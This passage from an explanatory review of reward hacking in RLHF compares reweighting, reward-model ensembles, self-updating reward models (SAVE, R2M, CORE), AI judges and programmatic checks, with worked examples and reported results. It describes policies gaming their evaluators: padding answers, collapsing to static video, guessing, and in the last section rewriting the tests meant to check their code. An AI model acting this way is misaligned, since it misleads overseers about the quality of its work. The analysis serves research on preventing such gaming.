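| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries but small on chat, and only the first row is an average of several runs. The method takes little extra compute, since three stages took 653 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

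Weights this close to 1 can't easily explain such gains. The ablations suggest that the gains come partly from moving the KL penalty's starting point. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a single run of ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the starting point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. By the formula for the best policy, moving the starting point once has the same effect as halving β. Ackermann and colleagues also tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO, which helped, but not as much as the full method.

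The remaining four points may come from switching reward models. A second model fitted to the same labels can have different random errors, so the policy can't keep exploiting the first model's errors. A run that refitted the reward model with equal weights would test this, but the ablations don't include one.

A toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights, gives better evidence for the weighting itself. Their reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary training stagnated, while three rounds with reweighting produced a nearly optimal policy.

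Short intervals worked badly here, unlike in Asghari and colleagues' experiments with fresh labels. Refitting every 100,000 samples worked better than refitting every 50,000 or 25,000, and refitting every 10,000 was much worse. This is probably because PPO's value function was inaccurate for a while after each reset. A shorter interval might work if the developer kept the value function.

Reweighting can't help with responses that never appeared in the old data. The formula still gives such a response a weight, but there is no label to multiply by it. If the original policy wrote a response only once in 100 million times, a set of 10,000 old responses would almost certainly not include it. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every labelled response, which a developer won't have for responses written by people or by an unknown model.

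### Lowering scores that reward models disagree about

A developer can fit several reward models to the same labels and train the policy on their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. To see what this can fix, split model j's score into three parts:

r_j(y) = u(y) + c(y) + e_j(y)

Here u is the true reward, c is an error that all the models share, and e_j is model j's own error. Averaging K models leaves c unchanged, but divides the standard deviation of the e_j by √K if they are independent. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes c, so no measure of disagreement can detect it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same argument geometrically.

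Suppose five reward models score a padded answer, whose true reward is −2. They score the other answers correctly, and the policy trains at β = 0.5.

| | Errors mostly separate | Error mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a padded answer | 4, 2, 1, 0, −2 | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 |
| Padded answers after training on the average | 0.5% | 65% |
| Padded answers after training on the lowest score | 0.001% | 55% |

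Either method almost eliminates padding when the five reward models make different errors. Neither does much if all five have learned to score longer answers higher, and because their scores then differ little, the developer gets no warning.

Experiments fit this pattern. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* concludes from earlier work that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially when the models already differ before reward-model training. It also concludes that ensembles can't remove errors the models share, such as the one involving the wordy reply in Eisenstein and colleagues' example. Using different data for each model helps only if the datasets don't share a misleading pattern.

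*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking lists of items, tries to separate its models' errors by giving each model different batches from the same data stream. It then subtracts 0.01 standard deviations from their average score. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't correct shared bias and that its experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect. In the example with separate errors, such a penalty would lower the padded score only from 1 to 0.98, so nearly all of the reduction would come from averaging.

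Larger penalties can work when disagreement tracks error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the influence of rewards when several value estimates disagree or when simulated annotators give varied ratings. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that the expected error is no greater than some increasing function of these two kinds of disagreement, which fails when the estimates and ratings are consistent but wrong. The tests also did not include language models or real annotators.

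Disagreement may be more useful as a warning. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested this with AI models that simulate users, a different task from scoring responses. Given one invalid and one valid estimate of the difference between two quantities, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 87% of the time. Keeping only the 80% of estimates with the least disagreement reduced the invalid share from 63.7% to 54.8%.

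That reduction is close to the best that discarding a fifth of the estimates could achieve, since even removing only invalid ones would have left 54.6% of the remainder invalid. Nearly all the estimates the alarm flagged were wrong, but so were more than half of those on which the models agreed most. Strong disagreement is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but agreement doesn't justify skipping that check.

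Caution also makes it harder to discover good responses. Suppose some reward models correctly score a clarifying answer 3, and others score it −3. Training on the lowest score gives the answer −3, so the policy stops writing it. Asghari and colleagues used the same kind of disagreement to decide what to ask the labeller, who could then say which models were right.

### Updating the reward model on the policy's own responses

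Another approach updates the reward model on fresh output as the policy changes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SAVE, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, and *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents one for video. The three methods differ in how they decide which output is better.

| Method | Where the preference comes from | What is new in each update |
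|---|---|---|
| SAVE | The reward model's score, compared with its own prediction of the average score | The policy's latest responses |
| R2M | The reward model's highest and lowest scores | The latest responses and the policy's internal activations |
| CORE | Old labels on real videos, plus a rule that a preferred real video beats a generated one | The generator's latest videos |

**SAVE** adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. The policy generates a group of responses, and SAVE labels those that score well above the prediction as good and those well below it as bad, discarding the rest. It then updates the reward model to score the good responses higher and the bad ones lower. Finally, it moves the prediction towards the group's actual average and trains the policy on the new scores.

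SAVE can't correct a mistake that the reward model makes confidently. In the example, the policy trained at β = 0.5 has an average score of 2.74. SAVE treats padded answers as good because they score 4, above that average, and thorough answers as bad because they score 1. The update would widen the gap in the wrong direction. SAVE could still help where a reward model is usually right but inconsistent, because training on its clearer judgements may improve the others.

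Wang and colleagues started with a three-billion-parameter reward model that averaged 76.0% accuracy on six public benchmarks. Further training on existing preference data raised this to 76.4%. SAVE reached 77.3% with a four-billion-parameter policy, but 76.5% when that policy stayed frozen, so responses from a changing policy seem slightly more useful. However, benchmarks with fixed responses don't show whether the reward model became more accurate on this policy's output.

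Training a new policy against the improved reward model gives more relevant evidence. That policy had a length-corrected win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained on the original reward model. An AI model judged both policies, and Wang and colleagues say human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

Small changes to the method made a big difference to accuracy. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses left it at 76.1%. Replacing the learned prediction with the group's actual average reduced it to 68.6%, which is surprising because the prediction is trained to match that average. This may be because a group's own average nearly always falls between its responses, so it splits even equally good answers into good and bad. With a learned prediction, the whole group can fall on one side, and SAVE then discards it.

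**R2M** also pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, but its reward model reads the policy's last-layer activations as well as the text. After each policy update, R2M trains only the final scoring layer and the part that reads these activations, which keeps the computation low. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores within a group, because they tend to bunch together as the policy's responses become more alike.

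The activations do contain information about preferences, since in the policy's deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar activations than responses with different labels. But activations can't show what people would think of a new kind of response. The preference still comes from the reward model's existing scores, and spreading those scores makes the model more decisive whether or not it is right.

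*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports gains for R2M of 2.9 to 6.1 points in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and 6.3 points on TL;DR summaries. When Wang and colleagues compared R2M with their own method, SAVE, they found length-corrected gains for R2M of 0.3 and 1.1 points. The true benefit is unclear because they used other models and a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and had an interest in SAVE doing better.

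**CORE.** Su and colleagues first trained a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters against a frozen reward model, which scores the generator's compressed internal representation of a video. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, but a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality also fell.

CORE instead updates the reward model ten times before each generator update. Each time, the reward model learns to score a preferred real video above both a less-preferred real video and a newly generated one. Without the comparison between real videos, it might learn only to recognise generated footage.

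Su and colleagues also provide the best test of whether a policy and an updated reward model can converge on the same new error. In two runs, they kept training the reward model on the generator's latest videos while training the generator to reach a fixed high score. Motion first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the videos became almost static, which improved their scores for smoothness and consistency from frame to frame. The runs collapsed even though the reward model had just been trained on the generator's output.

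The full method keeps the same schedule but changes the generator's objective. Training stops pushing the generator's score up once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, and a second term pulls the generator's internal features towards that video's. With the score limit alone, motion stayed at about the level of the untrained generator. Adding the second term raised it by 12 to 15 points, largely because the generator copied the movement in the real videos. CORE therefore avoided collapse by limiting optimisation, and much of its improvement came from imitation.

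Its overall benefit is also uncertain. In the main results, CORE averages 84.05 on six quality measures, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. But in the appendix, which is supposed to list every run, the two runs of the full method average about 81.0 and 81.4. CORE was measured at step 600, whereas the slower of the two failed runs still looked good at step 400 and had collapsed by step 750.

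CORE's rule that a preferred real example ranks above a generated one would be risky for text. Labellers often prefer a trained model's answer to one written by a person, and the rule would train the reward model to score the person's answer higher.

Treating the most common response as the better one is no safer. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that has the policy write ten responses, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better. On summaries with the smaller Pythia model, it won 57% of comparisons, against 63% for ordinary PPO, though its results varied widely between runs. In the padded-answer example, the largest group after training would usually be the padded answers, so the method would label one of them as better.

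*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on the same blind spots. The evidence here supports treating this as a real danger, but not as inevitable. The gains from SAVE and R2M show that self-updating can help while the reward model's confident scores are mostly right, but detecting when they no longer are requires a judgement from outside the loop.

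### Replacing the human judge with an AI model

An AI labeller can judge the policy's latest responses whenever the developer wants, so the developer can relabel after nearly every update. Frequent relabelling keeps the reward model's scores close to the AI labeller's judgments on current text, but it can't correct the labeller's errors, which include its own mistakes and any human errors it learned to copy. If the developer uses the same version of the labeller throughout, it is still a frozen judge, and training can still lead the policy to text that it overrates.

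A large AI model used as a judge may take longer to become unreliable as the policy's responses change. It has learned from much more varied text than a small reward model fitted to a few thousand comparisons, so it will probably judge more kinds of response accurately. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the reward reflects the AI judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences, which the policy can learn to exploit.

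Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 nano shows why such errors are easy to miss. This OpenAI model both labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparison, in which their method raised the win rate from 57% to 70%. The result shows that the policy's responses matched GPT-4.1 nano's preferences better, but not whether people would agree. To remove a slight bias towards whichever response came first, the researchers asked for each final judgement in both orders, but this wouldn't reveal a preference for long answers.

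A developer with a small budget for human labels can use them to check the AI labeller on the policy's current responses. The earlier test with 100 human comparisons would reveal a preference for padding in an AI labeller as readily as in a reward model. Fixing a smaller or less obvious bias would require more labels, but far fewer than having people judge every batch.

### Checking answers with a program

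In mathematics and programming, a program can sometimes replace the reward model by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. This removes the usual off-distribution problem because there are no preference labels to go out of date.

However, the check covers only part of what people care about. A policy that guesses correctly on a question with four options earns the same reward as one that works out the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that rewarding only final answers can encourage guesses and made-up reasoning. A policy with access to tools may even rewrite the tests meant to check its code. Running the check more often fixes none of these problems. Someone has to notice the gap and write a better check, which requires the same kind of judgement about new behaviour as a fresh label.

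Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. For example, a program could check whether advice to someone panicking about a presentation is under 200 words, but not whether it would calm them down. When Wang and colleagues used PRIME, a method built around checkable answers, to train the four-billion-parameter policy on open-ended instructions, the policy's length-corrected win rate fell from 50.0% to 43.4%.
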